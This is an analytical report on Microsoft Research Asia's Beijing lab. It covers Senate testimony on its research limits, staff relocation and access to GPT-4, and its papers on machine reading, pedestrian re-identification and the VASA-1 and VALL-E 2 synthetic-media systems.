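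The written answers are the best guide to what Microsoft promised about collaborations, because the company had time to choose the words. For the lab's own research, there are only Smith's spoken answer and two journalists' paraphrases. Reuters replaced his three verbs with one, and a reader who saw only that version would wrongly think that Microsoft had promised to do no facial recognition research in China. The lab's papers are better evidence of what its researchers were free to study.

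Microsoft wrote the limit on synthetic media to keep the lab away from harmful uses, but it could also get in the way of safety work. If the lab and a Chinese university wanted to build a tool to detect faked videos, Microsoft would have to turn the project down on a literal reading of its written answers, because the work would involve synthetic media. Microsoft would have some reason for caution, since a forger can use a detector to improve a fake.

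Microsoft's later comments have been less specific. In June 2024 Smith told a House committee that a company in China must know its guardrails and what it won't do, and that Microsoft did, but he did not list them in that answer. The company's comments in an August 2026 Reuters report were about its business. It said it remained committed to the Chinese market and worked under regulations that applied to every international supplier. For the research limits, Reuters cited the 2023 testimony. Those limits may have changed since then, particularly as systems that generate images and speech have become a much larger part of AI.

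The examples Smith gave the Senate also left out what the lab is allowed to receive from the rest of Microsoft. Staff told reporters, for example, that the company kept Beijing researchers off the teams with early access to GPT-4, but neither his testimony nor the written answers mentioned such a limit.

### Microsoft's reasons for keeping the lab

In the written answers, Microsoft argued that the United States is safer when it leads the world in technology, and that the company's work in China helps by giving it "access to world-class talent" and keeping it at the centre of the global industry. Smith made a more general case for engagement in January 2024, saying that countries succeed by learning from the rest of the world.

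Microsoft's other main argument was that research at MSRA "is made public and freely available globally". This is a reasonable answer to the fear that the lab secretly passes technology to China, but it is probably not true of all the lab's research, since some of it went into products.

Open publication weakens some of Microsoft's other claims. A university on the Entity List can read the lab's papers even though its professors can't work with the lab. The partner limits withhold unpublished work, money and training, but not published findings. Publication also gives Chinese competitors the same findings as Microsoft. Running the lab gives Microsoft an advantage over them mostly because it employs the researchers, for as long as they stay.

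Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the Senate hearing, asked Smith whether he was satisfied that Microsoft could stop others from misusing or stealing its technology in China, and could keep the people it trained there "from serving bad purposes". Smith said he felt good about the company's record and its vigilance over what services it offered, to whom, and how they were used. He then turned to export controls and suggested that the government combine its rules on chips, cloud computing and AI models. He did not answer the question about the people Microsoft trained, which matters most for a research lab.

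Smith told Hawley that China brought in 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue, and Hawley replied that the company could then afford to leave. Smith asked whether that would be right, and said that if General Motors does business in China, it is better off keeping its secrets in a data centre run by an American company. That is an argument for a cloud business in China, which Microsoft could run without a research lab.

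Microsoft did not tell the senators how much it had invested in Chinese AI, writing that it tracked AI spending by business unit and not by region. According to the New York Times article, in 2018 Microsoft put its research and development spending in China over the previous decade at more than $1 billion. AI spending is harder to separate out, but Microsoft could probably have offered an estimate.

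### Chinese law and requests for data

In its written questions, the Senate also asked how often the Chinese government had requested user data from Microsoft's operations in China, under a national security law or for any other reason. Microsoft replied that it had received 25 legal requests from Chinese law enforcement between January 2021 and December 2022. It said it had rejected all of them and released no customer data.

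This is the most exact figure in the answers, but it covers less than the question asked about. Microsoft counted requests from law enforcement and did not say whether China's intelligence services had asked for anything. It also said that a separate company operates the data centres for its cloud services in China, and that this company must by contract follow Microsoft's policies when a government asks for data. Microsoft did not say whether the 25 included requests made to that company.

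Smith was less careful about this on 13 June 2024, at a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing about a Chinese hack of US officials' email accounts through Microsoft's systems. He said that Microsoft ran some data centres in China so that American companies could keep their trade secrets in "an American data center" (official transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security, *A Cascade of Security Failures*, 2025). Asked what access the Chinese government had to them, he answered "None", and said he always made sure the company refused anything close to a request. He did not mention the Chinese operator in that exchange.

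The Washington Times (2024) quoted a critic, Geoffrey Cain of the Tech Integrity Project, who said that Microsoft had not always refused Beijing. He said that under a 2003 agreement, Microsoft gave a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security access to its source code as a condition of selling Windows in China. This doesn't contradict Smith, who was talking about customers' data two decades later, but it does show that Microsoft has agreed to sensitive requests when it wanted the business.

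Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, asked about China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with the country's intelligence services. Smith first described a different Chinese rule, on reporting software flaws. Gimenez then read out a summary of the intelligence law and asked whether Microsoft complied with it. "No, we do not," Smith said. He said Microsoft had no waiver, but that some countries don't always apply the laws they enact, and that China didn't always apply this one.

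Gimenez said he didn't trust the answer. National Review's *Microsoft Claims It Is Exempt from China's National Intelligence Law* compared Smith's answer to the assurances of Huawei and TikTok. The headline is wrong, because Smith had said Microsoft had no exemption, but the comparison is fairer. American officials have long refused to accept a Chinese company's word that it would refuse its own government, and outsiders have no better way to check Microsoft's word. Smith may have meant that Microsoft had refused demands under the law, or that China had never made any.

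Smith did describe one safeguard. When Gimenez pointed out that Chinese police could arrest Microsoft's staff, Smith said there was no point, because the company had taken these decisions away from its Chinese employees and China would have to take the matter up with him. This could work for a formal demand that needs someone's approval, such as a request for a customer's emails. It would do little if the security services approached a researcher privately, because someone who can open a file can usually copy it without approval. In a lab, keeping sensitive material off the systems that staff can reach matters more.

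## What staff told reporters about access, closure and relocation

People who spoke to reporters anonymously said Microsoft planned to move some of its best Beijing researchers to Canada, kept others off the teams with early access to GPT-4, and considered closing the lab. Microsoft disputed some of these claims and confirmed few details of the rest.

Most of this section comes from four news reports. The Financial Times (June 2023) and the New York Times (January 2024) wrote mainly about the lab. The Wall Street Journal (May 2024) wrote mainly about engineers who build Microsoft's products, and Reuters (August 2026) covered both.

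### Visas for Vancouver

Four people with knowledge of the plans told the Financial Times that the lab had begun seeking visas to move top AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver. They said the move could affect 20 to 40 staff, according to *Microsoft plans to move top AI experts from China to Canada*, 赵's summary for the Chinese outlet JW Insights. That would have been 10 to 20 per cent of the roughly 200 research staff the lab had the following January. A person close to Microsoft gave a lower estimate for that year.

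The newspaper also quoted two researchers at the lab who were applying for Canadian visas. Both had recently turned down jobs at Chinese internet companies. Their accounts are good evidence of their own reasons for leaving, but the researchers may not have known how many colleagues would join them.

People who knew of the plan said it was a response to worsening relations between the United States and China, and to Chinese companies trying to hire the lab's researchers to build rivals to ChatGPT. One of the two researchers also worried that the Chinese authorities might harass employees. *Microsoft plans to relocate AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that staff had discussed this risk internally. The other researcher hoped that in a third country they could "regain the vibrant tech discussion from the old days", according to a copy of the article in Today in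 the Markets, *Microsoft to move AI experts from China to Canada*. Researchers told the Financial Times that working with Western colleagues had become harder and that Chinese officials were watching them more closely.

Before publication, Microsoft said it was opening a Vancouver lab that would be "organisationally aligned with MSRA" and would work more closely with its engineering teams in the city. It said the lab's staff would come from its research sites around the world, including China. After publication, it said the reported number was wrong and that there was no "so-called Vancouver Plan". Asia Times noted that Microsoft did not provide a corrected figure.

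In these replies, Microsoft rejected only a name and a number. It confirmed that it was opening the lab and that some of the staff would come from China. The figure of 20 to 40 is only an estimate by unnamed people, and Microsoft may have changed the plan.

The Financial Times wrote that the move threatened to gut an important training ground for Chinese engineers. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called this "pure exaggeration", since only some researchers from a single lab were leaving. The numbers support the Global Times's account, but losing 20 senior people who supervise students would damage training more than losing 20 recent graduates.

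### Early access to GPT-4

Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, gave small teams of its own staff access to GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. People who spoke to the New York Times said researchers in China were not allowed on those teams. They also said researchers in Vancouver could freely use OpenAI's systems and the computing power needed for advanced research.

The two claims concern different periods. Microsoft kept the Beijing researchers away from an unreleased model, while the claim about Vancouver refers to around January 2024, when GPT-4 was already a commercial product. Together, the claims support the view that Vancouver staff had better access, but they don't show how large the gap was at any one time.

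US export law probably did not require Microsoft to exclude the Beijing researchers. The first US control on model weights came almost two years after GPT-4, and someone can test a model without having its weights. Microsoft more likely excluded the researchers because of its own limits or a condition OpenAI had set.

By 2026 Microsoft was selling Chinese businesses access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service, although OpenAI itself does not serve China, according to Reuters. Microsoft had kept an earlier model from its own Beijing researchers, but that would have been a different kind of access. A team that tests an unfinished model learns much more than a customer who sends questions to a finished one, because the team can see what fails and how the developer tries to fix it.

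The exclusion hurts safety because a dangerous flaw is easiest to deal with before release, and a researcher in Beijing could not help find one in a system that Microsoft kept from them. It would matter less if Microsoft were warning a Chinese developer about a model already on sale, since both companies could test it.

Reuters reported that US controls on chips and AI models had restricted what Microsoft's engineers in China could use. The GPT-4 episode suggests that Microsoft was already withholding models before a rule specifically covered them.

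### Whether Microsoft considered closing the lab

Satya Nadella and Brad Smith were among the leaders who debated the lab's future, the New York Times reported. According to Benzinga's Spanish-language coverage of the article, the debate had gone on for at least a year, and the options included moving or closing the lab. The debate had therefore begun by about January 2023, within a few months of the first US controls on advanced AI chips.

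Peter Lee's denial that anyone had discussed closure conflicts with the accounts of the four people who spoke to the New York Times and the two who spoke to Reuters in August 2026. Microsoft did not answer Reuters' questions about what it was considering for China.

These may be fewer than six witnesses, because the same people may have spoken to both news organisations. But the accounts agree on the main point, and the second came more than two years after the first, long after the company had decided to keep the lab.

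Lee's denial could still be honest if Nadella and Smith discussed closure without him, or if he meant only that nobody had made a formal proposal. Neither explanation is very convincing, because the head of Microsoft Research would normally hear about a plan to close one of its largest labs, and "no discussion" would rule out informal talks too.

Microsoft's executives probably discussed closing the lab. Politicians were attacking it, and any serious review of its future would have included that option. There is much less evidence about how close they came to closing it, or whether anyone senior argued for doing so.

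One company source told Reuters that Microsoft had considered leaving China altogether in 2023, because some executives thought the country brought too much political risk for too little return. Three people said the company stayed because it had a profitable business serving Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which needed Western technology for their operations abroad. Two of them also said Microsoft wanted to keep its access to Chinese engineers. Neither reason requires a research lab in Beijing, although the lab helps with access to engineers.

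### The 2024 offers to engineers

In May 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had asked 700 to 800 people in China to consider moving abroad. Semafor's *Microsoft's offer to relocate China workers could hit Beijing's AI ambitions* described them as mostly engineers of Chinese nationality. *Microsoft's China AI teams face relocation amid US tightened restrictions*, by Lee and Chen in the Taiwanese outlet Digitimes, said the figure was a source's estimate.

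Lee and Chen named Cloud and AI (C+AI), Azure ML and Azure Core among the teams involved. All three are product teams in the wider Asia-Pacific group, and the offers would have reached about one in nine of that group's engineers.

*Microsoft asks China-based AI workers to move overseas amid rising US-China tensions*, by Feng and Pan in the South China Morning Post, cites two people who gave a similar account. They said staff had to decide by 7 June, about three weeks after the offers. The destinations included the United States, Australia and Ireland. One of the two people said staff could keep their jobs in China if they preferred, and one said Microsoft had stopped hiring there.

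Two Chinese state media outlets, The Paper and Yicai, gave a much lower figure of 100 or more, according to CNN's *Microsoft asks some employees in China to move to other countries*. The Paper also quoted an employee who said "everyone is confused". Their figure doesn't contradict the Journal's, since 700 is also more than 100, and a source in one team might know only about that team's offers.

Microsoft confirmed that it had offered "a subset of employees" what it called an "optional internal transfer opportunity". It told the state newspaper China Daily that the number was small and that people who stayed could keep their current jobs. Quartz, citing the Journal, reported that Microsoft had told staff the moves would boost its cloud and AI work around the world.

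Lee and Chen wrote that Microsoft had told staff to relocate or resign, and attributed the choice between relocation and termination to the Chinese outlet Tencent. They also repeated rumours that the company had assigned each team a destination, with C+AI going to Seattle and Azure ML to Australia. The claim about resignation is probably wrong, because Microsoft, one of the Post's sources and Yicai all said that people could stay. But an engineer might still have felt pushed if their manager and half their team moved to Seattle and Microsoft did not replace them, because the jobs left in China would be less attractive.

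Reuters' two sources later said that Microsoft had offered relocation to 1,000 top engineers in 2024 and that about a third had accepted, which is the only known acceptance rate. Microsoft again confirmed the offers but gave no details.

| Offer or plan | People concerned | Number | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver, 2023 | Researchers at the Beijing lab | 20 to 40 | Four people who spoke to the Financial Times; Microsoft disputed it |
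| Several countries, May 2024 | Mostly cloud engineers | 100 or more | The Paper and Yicai |
| Several countries, May 2024 | Mostly cloud and machine-learning engineers | 700 to 800 | The Wall Street Journal |
| Several countries, 2024 | "Top engineers" in China | 1,000, of whom about a third accepted | Two people who spoke to Reuters |

The last two rows probably describe the same programme. Reuters' sources said the offers were for the United States and three other Western countries. According to Quartz, the Journal listed the United States, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. The difference between 800 and 1,000 could come from later offers or rounding.

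By Reuters' figures, a little over 300 people agreed to go. Some may not have left, because accepting an offer comes before getting a visa and moving a family. It would also be wrong to apply this acceptance rate to the lab, because nobody has published a rate for its researchers. The two researchers who spoke to the Financial Times wanted to move, but people who are keen to leave may also be keener to talk about it.

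Both of Reuters' sources said many senior engineers had instead left for Chinese universities and technology companies. "Many" is hard to interpret without a number, because Microsoft always loses some staff. Alain Crozier, who ran its China operations until 2021, said the company had reduced its annual turnover from roughly 17% in the mid-2010s to under 10%. Microsoft had about 9,000 employees in China in 2022, so even 9% turnover would mean about 800 departures a year. A rise in turnover after 2024 would be better evidence of unusual losses than a list of people who left.

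Individual cases can also mislead. Shi reported in *Lead Microsoft AI scientist Li Hongzhi joins China's Tongji University* that Li, a former head of generative AI at Microsoft Asia, had joined the university in Shanghai. Li had returned to China from abroad, so his move doesn't show that an engineer turned down relocation in order to stay, even though it resembles the departures Reuters described.

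### Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore

Since the first US chip controls, MSRA has opened sites in Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore. Only the Vancouver site is clearly linked to the reported effort to move people out of Beijing.

Microsoft Research's page for the Vancouver lab (2023), last updated in March 2026, lists 11 researchers. It does not show which of them came from Beijing, and it may leave out managers, engineers and new recruits. The count is well below the 20 to 40 people in the Financial Times report and fits better with the lower estimate from the person close to Microsoft. However, some of those who moved may have since left or joined other teams.

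The Vancouver lab works mostly on using language models to design and run the computing systems behind cloud services and AI. This supports part of Microsoft's 2023 explanation, that it wanted the lab close to its engineers, because a company that only wanted a refuge for Beijing researchers could have let them continue their existing work. Microsoft already had 1,700 staff in Vancouver by March 2021, according to Hemmadi.

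Tokyo is a weaker example of relocation. Microsoft opened the site in 2024 to study AI for robots and other physical systems, neuroscience and well-being, the social effects of AI, and uses in industry, according to Microsoft Research's *Introducing Yasuyuki Matsushita*. Matsushita, who runs the site, worked at MSRA from 2003 to 2015, but Microsoft Research's *Yasuyuki Matsushita* shows that he returned to Microsoft from a professorship at Osaka University. Microsoft chose subjects that matched Japan's economic and social priorities, and it could have had good reasons to open the site even without trouble in Beijing.

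The Singapore lab opened in July 2025 as Microsoft's first research lab in Southeast Asia. The lab's page named one researcher that month (Microsoft Research, 2025), which is weak evidence of its current size. The lab works with three local universities, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board, a government agency. *One year in* (Microsoft Research, 2026) reports closer collaboration with government, universities and industry, but this is the company's own account.

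Job adverts give some idea of what the newer sites do. In May 2026 Microsoft was advertising for a senior researcher in Vancouver to work on large foundation models (general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) and post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour. Microsoft's *Researcher* (2026), an advert from September, was for a job in Singapore researching foundation models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Both jobs would need substantial computing power. But researchers could do much of this work with an open-weight model, so the adverts don't show whether either site can use OpenAI's newest systems.

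The best evidence that Vancouver has privileged access is still the New York Times report, which was more than two and a half years old by autumn 2026. There is no comparable account from staff about Tokyo or Singapore. US law may also treat Chinese citizens at any of these sites differently from their colleagues, though in Vancouver it would allow them to do most of what a research job requires.

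Microsoft does not appear to have left Beijing. In September 2026 Microsoft Research Asia's web page still listed the Beijing and Shanghai labs with their addresses. Under "Leadership", the page listed Samir Mittal, a vice-president of research and development. The Singapore government's 2025 announcement had named Lidong Zhou as managing director. Microsoft may have changed the lab's leadership, or the page may list only one of several leaders.

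### Why people moved or stayed

Export controls are the most common explanation for the moves, and the timing fits. Microsoft's leaders began debating the lab's future around the time of the October 2022 chip rules, and the company was seeking Canadian visas by June 2023.

But the law did not force Microsoft to move anyone, because researchers in Beijing could have used advanced chips remotely in an American data centre. News coverage has sometimes oversimplified the legal position. Windows Central, for example, attributed the ban on chip shipments to President Biden's executive order on AI, but the ban came from BIS regulations that began a year earlier.

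Microsoft may have offered to relocate engineers from China in 2024 to prepare for rules that did not yet exist. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Offering Relocation Out Of China For AI, Cloud Engineers* presented the offers as a way to avoid US restrictions, and noted that Washington was considering limits on China's access to American AI models. The government was also considering new rules for cloud companies. It makes sense to move a cloud team before a rule disrupts its work, but Microsoft did not give this as its reason, and it may simply have wanted the engineers closer to headquarters.

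The risk of poaching explains the Vancouver plan better than it explains the 2024 relocation offers. The two researchers in the Financial Times report had job offers from Chinese companies, and demand for people like them had jumped after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. That risk would also explain why Microsoft wanted to move its best researchers and leave most of the lab in place. If the 2024 offers were also meant to prevent poaching, they worked badly, since about two-thirds of the engineers declined and many senior people went to the Chinese employers that Microsoft was worried about.

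Visas affected who could move and how quickly, but they were not a reason to leave. In 2024 Microsoft offered to help with visas for immediate family, which suggests it knew paperwork could deter people. Little public evidence exists on how many applications failed or how long they took.

Family ties are a good explanation for why so many people stayed in China. Reuters' sources mentioned them, and an engineer with three weeks to decide might have had to consider a spouse's job, a child's school and elderly parents. The short deadline could have led even some people who were willing to live abroad to decline.

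Engineers could apparently have turned down the offer and kept their jobs, so family does not explain why they left Microsoft. The more relevant reason the sources gave is that these engineers could do top-level research at Chinese universities and companies. Microsoft had restricted what its staff in China could work on and had reportedly stopped hiring there. Some of the limits meant to keep its knowledge away from Chinese rivals may therefore have encouraged experienced staff to join those rivals.

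## What the lab's papers show

The lab's papers are a useful check on both Microsoft's promises and the anonymous accounts, because the authors wrote them for other scientists, not to reassure a senator. A paper normally gives its date, its authors and their employers, and describes what they did. Some also name the computers the authors used.

The papers show that the lab worked with a Chinese military university in 2018 and with a civilian Chinese university on tracking pedestrians in 2023. They also show that it kept researching synthetic media after Microsoft told the Senate about its limits. They contain much less information about the lab's computing power.

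### The 2018 papers with a military university

In 2019 the Financial Times reported that MSRA researchers had written three papers with authors from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). The Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, oversees the university. The subjects included face analysis and machine reading, according to *Microsoft's AI research with Chinese military university fuels concerns*, an Agence France-Presse article in the South China Morning Post. Three papers from 2018 fit that description.

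Two of the papers are about programs that answer questions on a passage of text. Some of the best systems at the time ran many trained copies of a program and combined their answers, which was slow. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2018), in *Attention-Guided Answer Distillation for Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained 12 copies and then trained a single program to imitate them, while also training it to be less confident in the most plausible wrong answer. The single program ran 12 times as fast and scored only 0.4 points lower out of 100 on the main test. On versions of the test with misleading sentences added to the passages, it did slightly better than the 12 copies combined.

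*Read + Verify* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that answers questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. The program finds the most likely answer, checks whether the passage supports it, and declines to answer if the support is too weak. It scored 74.2 on a test where people score 89.5.

Each of these papers has four authors from NUDT. The first also has three from MSRA, and the second has two. Minghao Hu of NUDT, the lead author on both, did the work during an internship at Microsoft.

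The third paper, *Faces as Lighting Probes via Unsupervised Deep Highlight Extraction* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), describes a program that works out how a scene was lit from the shine on a person's skin. The program separates the highlights from the skin's own colour, then traces them back to the lights that caused them. The aim was to make virtual hats and sunglasses in phone apps look as if they were in the same light as the person wearing them, not to recognise faces. Two of the four authors belonged to both NUDT and Simon Fraser University in Canada. The only Microsoft author, Stephen Lin, gave his address as "Microsoft Research, Beijing".

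Yi and colleagues trained their program partly on MS Celeb, the database of faces that Hawley raised at the Senate hearing. The two NUDT authors may have been in Canada at the time, but the paper shows that people from a Chinese military university used the database and had a co-author at Microsoft in Beijing.

Helena Legarda of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said the methods in the joint papers "could very well be contributing" to China's crackdown on minorities in Xinjiang, where the authorities use facial recognition. Senator Marco Rubio said the work made Microsoft complicit in human rights abuses, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric surveillance raises ethics concerns for China-U.S. AI industry sharing*. That article describes the three papers as being about "artificial intelligence and facial analysis", although two of them are about reading text.

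The papers are weak evidence for these accusations. Removing glare from a photograph might help a facial recognition system a little, and a program that reads text could help a censor, but so could much other published research from any country. NUDT could also have read all three papers without helping to write them.

The internship is a better reason for concern. Hu spent time inside one of the world's leading AI labs, and its researchers helped him with work before it was published, which readers of the finished papers don't get. Microsoft replied in 2019 that the research fully complied with US and local laws and that it published the work so that everyone could benefit. Both points may be true, but neither covers what a military university gains when one of its researchers trains at the lab.

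The limit on military institutes that Microsoft later described to the Senate would have ruled out both of Hu's papers, so the limit stopped something the lab had been doing. The papers don't show that Microsoft broke a promise, because they came out about five years before it described the limit.

### Claims about sanctioned universities

Critics still accuse the lab of working with the wrong universities, but their evidence is often old or vague. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats invite Microsoft to advise Congress on CCP AI race* says Microsoft has a history of AI research with a military-run university, and cites the three papers that the Financial Times reported in 2019.

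*Microsoft in China*, a report by the consultancy Horizon Advisory on the risks Microsoft poses to US national security, makes the broader claim that MSRA collaborated on AI with universities linked to China's military industry. The claim appears in the report's summary, which gives no titles or dates. The introduction says that the lab "operates within an ecosystem" in which researchers often publish with such universities, which could be true even if nobody at the lab has done so.

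"Linked" is also a much looser word than "sanctioned". NUDT is part of the military. Other universities are civilian but on the Entity List, and many more have some military research or funding. A paper co-written with a professor from a university that only had military links would not break the limits in Microsoft's written answers, but it might break the broader promise of January 2024.

To show that the lab broke its limit on listed universities, a critic would need to name a paper, show that one of its authors worked for a listed university, and show that the collaboration continued after BIS listed that university. *PersonMAE* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) has three authors from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), two from MSRA and two from Microsoft's Cloud AI group. (The lead author is Hezhen Hu, not the Hu of the 2018 papers.) The paper was posted in November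 2023, and BIS added USTC to the Entity List in May 2024, so a critic who checked only USTC's current status would wrongly count it as a collaboration with a listed university.

The same paper can also have two dates. Minghao Hu and colleagues finished *Read + Verify* in August 2018, but the conference's copyright notice is dated 2019. If BIS had listed a partner university between those dates, the paper could have looked like a breach in one database and not in another. Research also takes months to write up, and journals can take a year or more to publish it. Papers from 2026 may therefore describe work from 2024, and if Microsoft tightened a limit today, published papers might not reflect it until late 2027.

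### Tracking pedestrians

The subject of the 2023 paper is a bigger problem for Microsoft than the choice of partner. The paper is about person re-identification, which means finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. Police could use this to follow someone across a city, even if no camera had a clear view of their face.

Hu, Dong and colleagues trained their system on about 4.2 million internet pictures of pedestrians. For each picture, they hid much of one part and made the system predict the whole of another, overlapping part. This taught it to cope with badly cropped pictures and people partly hidden behind cars, trees or other pedestrians. It learned to use details such as clothing and the colour of a bag. On a hard standard test with 4,101 people, it scored 79.8 out of 100, eight points higher than the previous best method.

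The paper appeared online two months after Brad Smith testified. It is consistent with his spoken answer, because a research paper is not a service, but it is harder to reconcile with the written limit on collaborations in sensitive areas "such as" facial recognition. Matching people by their clothes and bags is technically not facial recognition, as Microsoft could argue, but it's hard to think of a reason to restrict facial recognition that would not also apply to following people from camera to camera.

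The paper is therefore the best published evidence that the lab's practice was looser than the limits Microsoft described. It doesn't prove a broken promise, because the researchers may have finished the work before the limit applied, or before anyone at the lab thought it covered this subject. A similar paper based on work started in 2025 would be much harder to explain.

### Talking faces and cloned voices

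In April 2024 the lab presented VASA-1, a synthetic media system that turns one photograph and a recording of speech into a video of the person talking. In *VASA-1*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained one program to separate a face's appearance and identity from its movements, and a second to produce movements that fit the speech, including blinks, glances and turns of the head. The first program then applies those movements to the photograph.

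VASA-1's videos were much more realistic than those of earlier systems. On a standard measure of video quality, where lower is better, VASA-1 scored 106, the best of three older systems scored 210, and real video scored 29. VASA-1 could also produce video live, with a delay of about a sixth of a second, on a desktop computer with a single graphics card. A fraudster could use a system like this to impersonate someone on a video call.

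All nine authors listed their affiliation as "Microsoft Research Asia", without a city. The lab has sites in several countries, so this does not show where they worked, but most were probably in Beijing.

VALL-E 2, which copies a person's voice from a short recording, followed two months later. An earlier version needed only three seconds of speech. It turned sound into a series of codes and predicted the next code much as a chatbot predicts the next word, but it sometimes got stuck in a loop. In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) fixed this by changing how the system picks a code when it has started to repeat itself. They also grouped the codes, which made the system faster. On two collections of recorded speech, the copies scored better than real recordings for accuracy, naturalness and likeness to the speaker. The researchers called this "human parity" and warned that it applied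 only to those two collections.

This paper is harder to connect with the lab. The lead author, Sanyuan Chen, did the work as a Microsoft intern but gave "independent researcher" as an affiliation. The other eight gave "Microsoft Corporation". But one of them, Furu Wei, was an MSRA author on both of the 2018 machine-reading papers, and Microsoft Research now lists him as the lab's chief scientist. A search for papers with "Microsoft Research Asia" in the affiliation would miss this one.

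Microsoft has described its limits in four different ways, and whether these papers break them depends on the version.

| Paper | Smith's testimony, September 2023 | Written answers | Microsoft's statement, January 2024 | Reuters, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian tracking with USTC, November 2023 | Allowed, because it is not a service | Probably not allowed | Came out before the statement | Probably not allowed |
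| VASA-1, April 2024 | Allowed if it is not a focus | Allowed, because every author was from the lab | Allowed only if "restrictions" left room for it | Probably not allowed |
| VALL-E 2, June 2024 | Allowed if it is not a focus | Allowed, unless it counts as a collaboration with a Chinese university | Allowed only if "restrictions" left room for it | Probably not allowed |

VASA-1 had no outside partner, so it did not break a limit on collaborations. VALL-E 2 probably didn't break one either, but its lead author, labeled an "independent researcher", could still have been a student at the time.

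The lab's leaders evidently knew about VASA-1. Baining Guo, now the lab's deputy managing director, co-wrote the paper and advised on the direction of the research. The paper also thanks Lidong Zhou, the managing director, for discussing the project. Either Microsoft's limits allowed the lab's own staff to study synthetic media, or its leaders made an exception. The first is more likely, because it matches the written answers and because the lab published the work under its own name.

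The papers also show that Reuters' summary overstates the limits if "other sensitive technologies" includes synthetic media. Microsoft published VASA-1 three months after telling the New York Times about its restrictions. It probably would not have done so if it did no synthetic media research in China, unless all nine authors had been working abroad.

The lab continued this work after the Senate hearing. In November 2025, more than two years later, Microsoft posted a page for Microsoft Research's *VASA-3D* (2025), a 3D successor to VASA-1. Guo and at least one other VASA-1 author worked on it. Senior people have returned to the subject over several years, so it looks like an established line of research, though a few projects in a lab of this size may not amount to the "focus" on synthetic media that Smith had denied.

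### The decision not to release them

Microsoft published the papers but did not release the systems. The Stack quotes a post of 15 April 2024 in which the VASA-1 researchers said they had "no plans to release an online demo, API, product, additional implementation details". (An API lets other programs use a system over the internet.) *VASA 1*, a copy of the project page, includes the same statement, and there the researchers also acknowledge that people could misuse the method and say that its videos still contain identifiable flaws.

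Chen and colleagues likewise called VALL-E 2 "purely a research project" and had no plans to put it into a product or open it to the public. They warned that people could use it to impersonate a speaker or fool a voice identification system, and wrote that any version for real-world use should include a way to confirm that speakers consent to the use of their voices and a program that detects synthetic speech.

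These decisions reduce the risk of misuse but do not limit what the lab studies. Microsoft told the Washington Examiner that it reviews sensitive uses of AI across the company, in both research and products. Such a review could allow a team to build a system but not release it, which is consistent with what happened to VASA-1. Neither the VASA-1 paper nor the VALL-E 2 paper shows whether a review took place or who made the decision.

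Microsoft also defends the lab by saying that it makes its work public, which is only partly true of VASA-1. Anyone can read the paper, which explains the design, gives the size of both programs and names a public collection of videos used for training. Microsoft kept the code and the finished model, which would stop an ordinary fraudster but might only delay a skilled team. Even with a tenth of the training clips, the system matched lips and head movements to speech better than the older systems. A Chinese company with good engineers could probably have built something similar.

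Safety researchers who find a way to defeat an AI model's safeguards often have to decide how much to publish. They can describe the method in general terms and withhold the details that would make an attack easy. Microsoft's lab has experience making this decision for its own systems, but in these two cases the withheld details stayed inside the company. The papers give no sign that Microsoft shared those details privately with another developer, in China or elsewhere.

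### The computers behind the papers

Authors often name their hardware so that others can repeat the work. Minghao Hu and colleagues ran all experiments in their first 2018 paper on a single Nvidia Tesla P100, a data-centre chip. For VASA-1, Xu and colleagues used a workstation with four Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics cards, a machine many university departments could afford. They trained the first program for about seven days and the second for about three.

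The lab could build one of the most convincing talking-face systems of 2024 without a large cluster, so controls on advanced chips would do little to stop research of this kind. If Microsoft or the US government wants to keep a lab in China from working on synthetic media, it needs a rule that specifically restricts that subject.

The hardware is weaker evidence of what the lab had available. A team may use four cards because it needs only four or because it can't get more. Researchers who expect to have few chips also choose projects that need few, so a shortage could affect which papers get written without any author mentioning it. The small machine used for VASA-1 fits the staff accounts of better computing access in Vancouver, but it fits equal access at both sites just as well.

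Large numbers of chips would be hard to interpret too. Suppose that an MSRA paper from 2026 reported training a model on 64 advanced data-centre chips. Some readers would take this as proof that Microsoft had got restricted chips into Beijing, but there are several other explanations:

- The chips were in a Microsoft data centre in the United States, and researchers in Beijing used them remotely.
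- A co-author in Vancouver or Redmond ran the training, while the Beijing authors designed the method.
- The chips were in another Asian country, where both the rules and the availability differ from China's.
- The chips were in Beijing, because Microsoft had a licence or had bought them before the relevant control took effect.

US law allows the first of these, and it would be the easiest for a company that runs its own cloud service. The paper would show that somebody on the team could use 64 chips, which would suggest that export controls had not cut the team off from serious computing power. But it would not show where the chips were, or that anyone had broken the law.

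Some papers specify which authors did what. Xu and colleagues name three people who did most of the programming and training for VASA-1, which is more than many teams disclose. To test the claim that Vancouver had better access, an outsider would also need to know where those people and their computers were. Microsoft could easily publish this but has little reason to, because proof that Beijing researchers were using powerful chips in America would be politically awkward, even though the practice would be legal.

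### Work that never becomes a paper

The lab also does work that outsiders never see. Some of it goes into products, and some projects fail. Microsoft told the Washington Examiner that full-time staff and interns in China must sign confidentiality and intellectual property agreements to prevent accidental leaks. Such agreements are normal in a company lab, but they mean that at least some work is secret for a time.

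This makes the papers better evidence that Microsoft broke its word than that it kept it. A single paper is enough to show that the lab did research on synthetic media, but papers on other subjects can't show that it does no quantum computing. If a search found no quantum papers from the lab, the most likely reason would be that Microsoft kept its word, because researchers build their reputations on publications and would be reluctant to spend years on work they had to hide. But a small confidential project would also leave no published papers.

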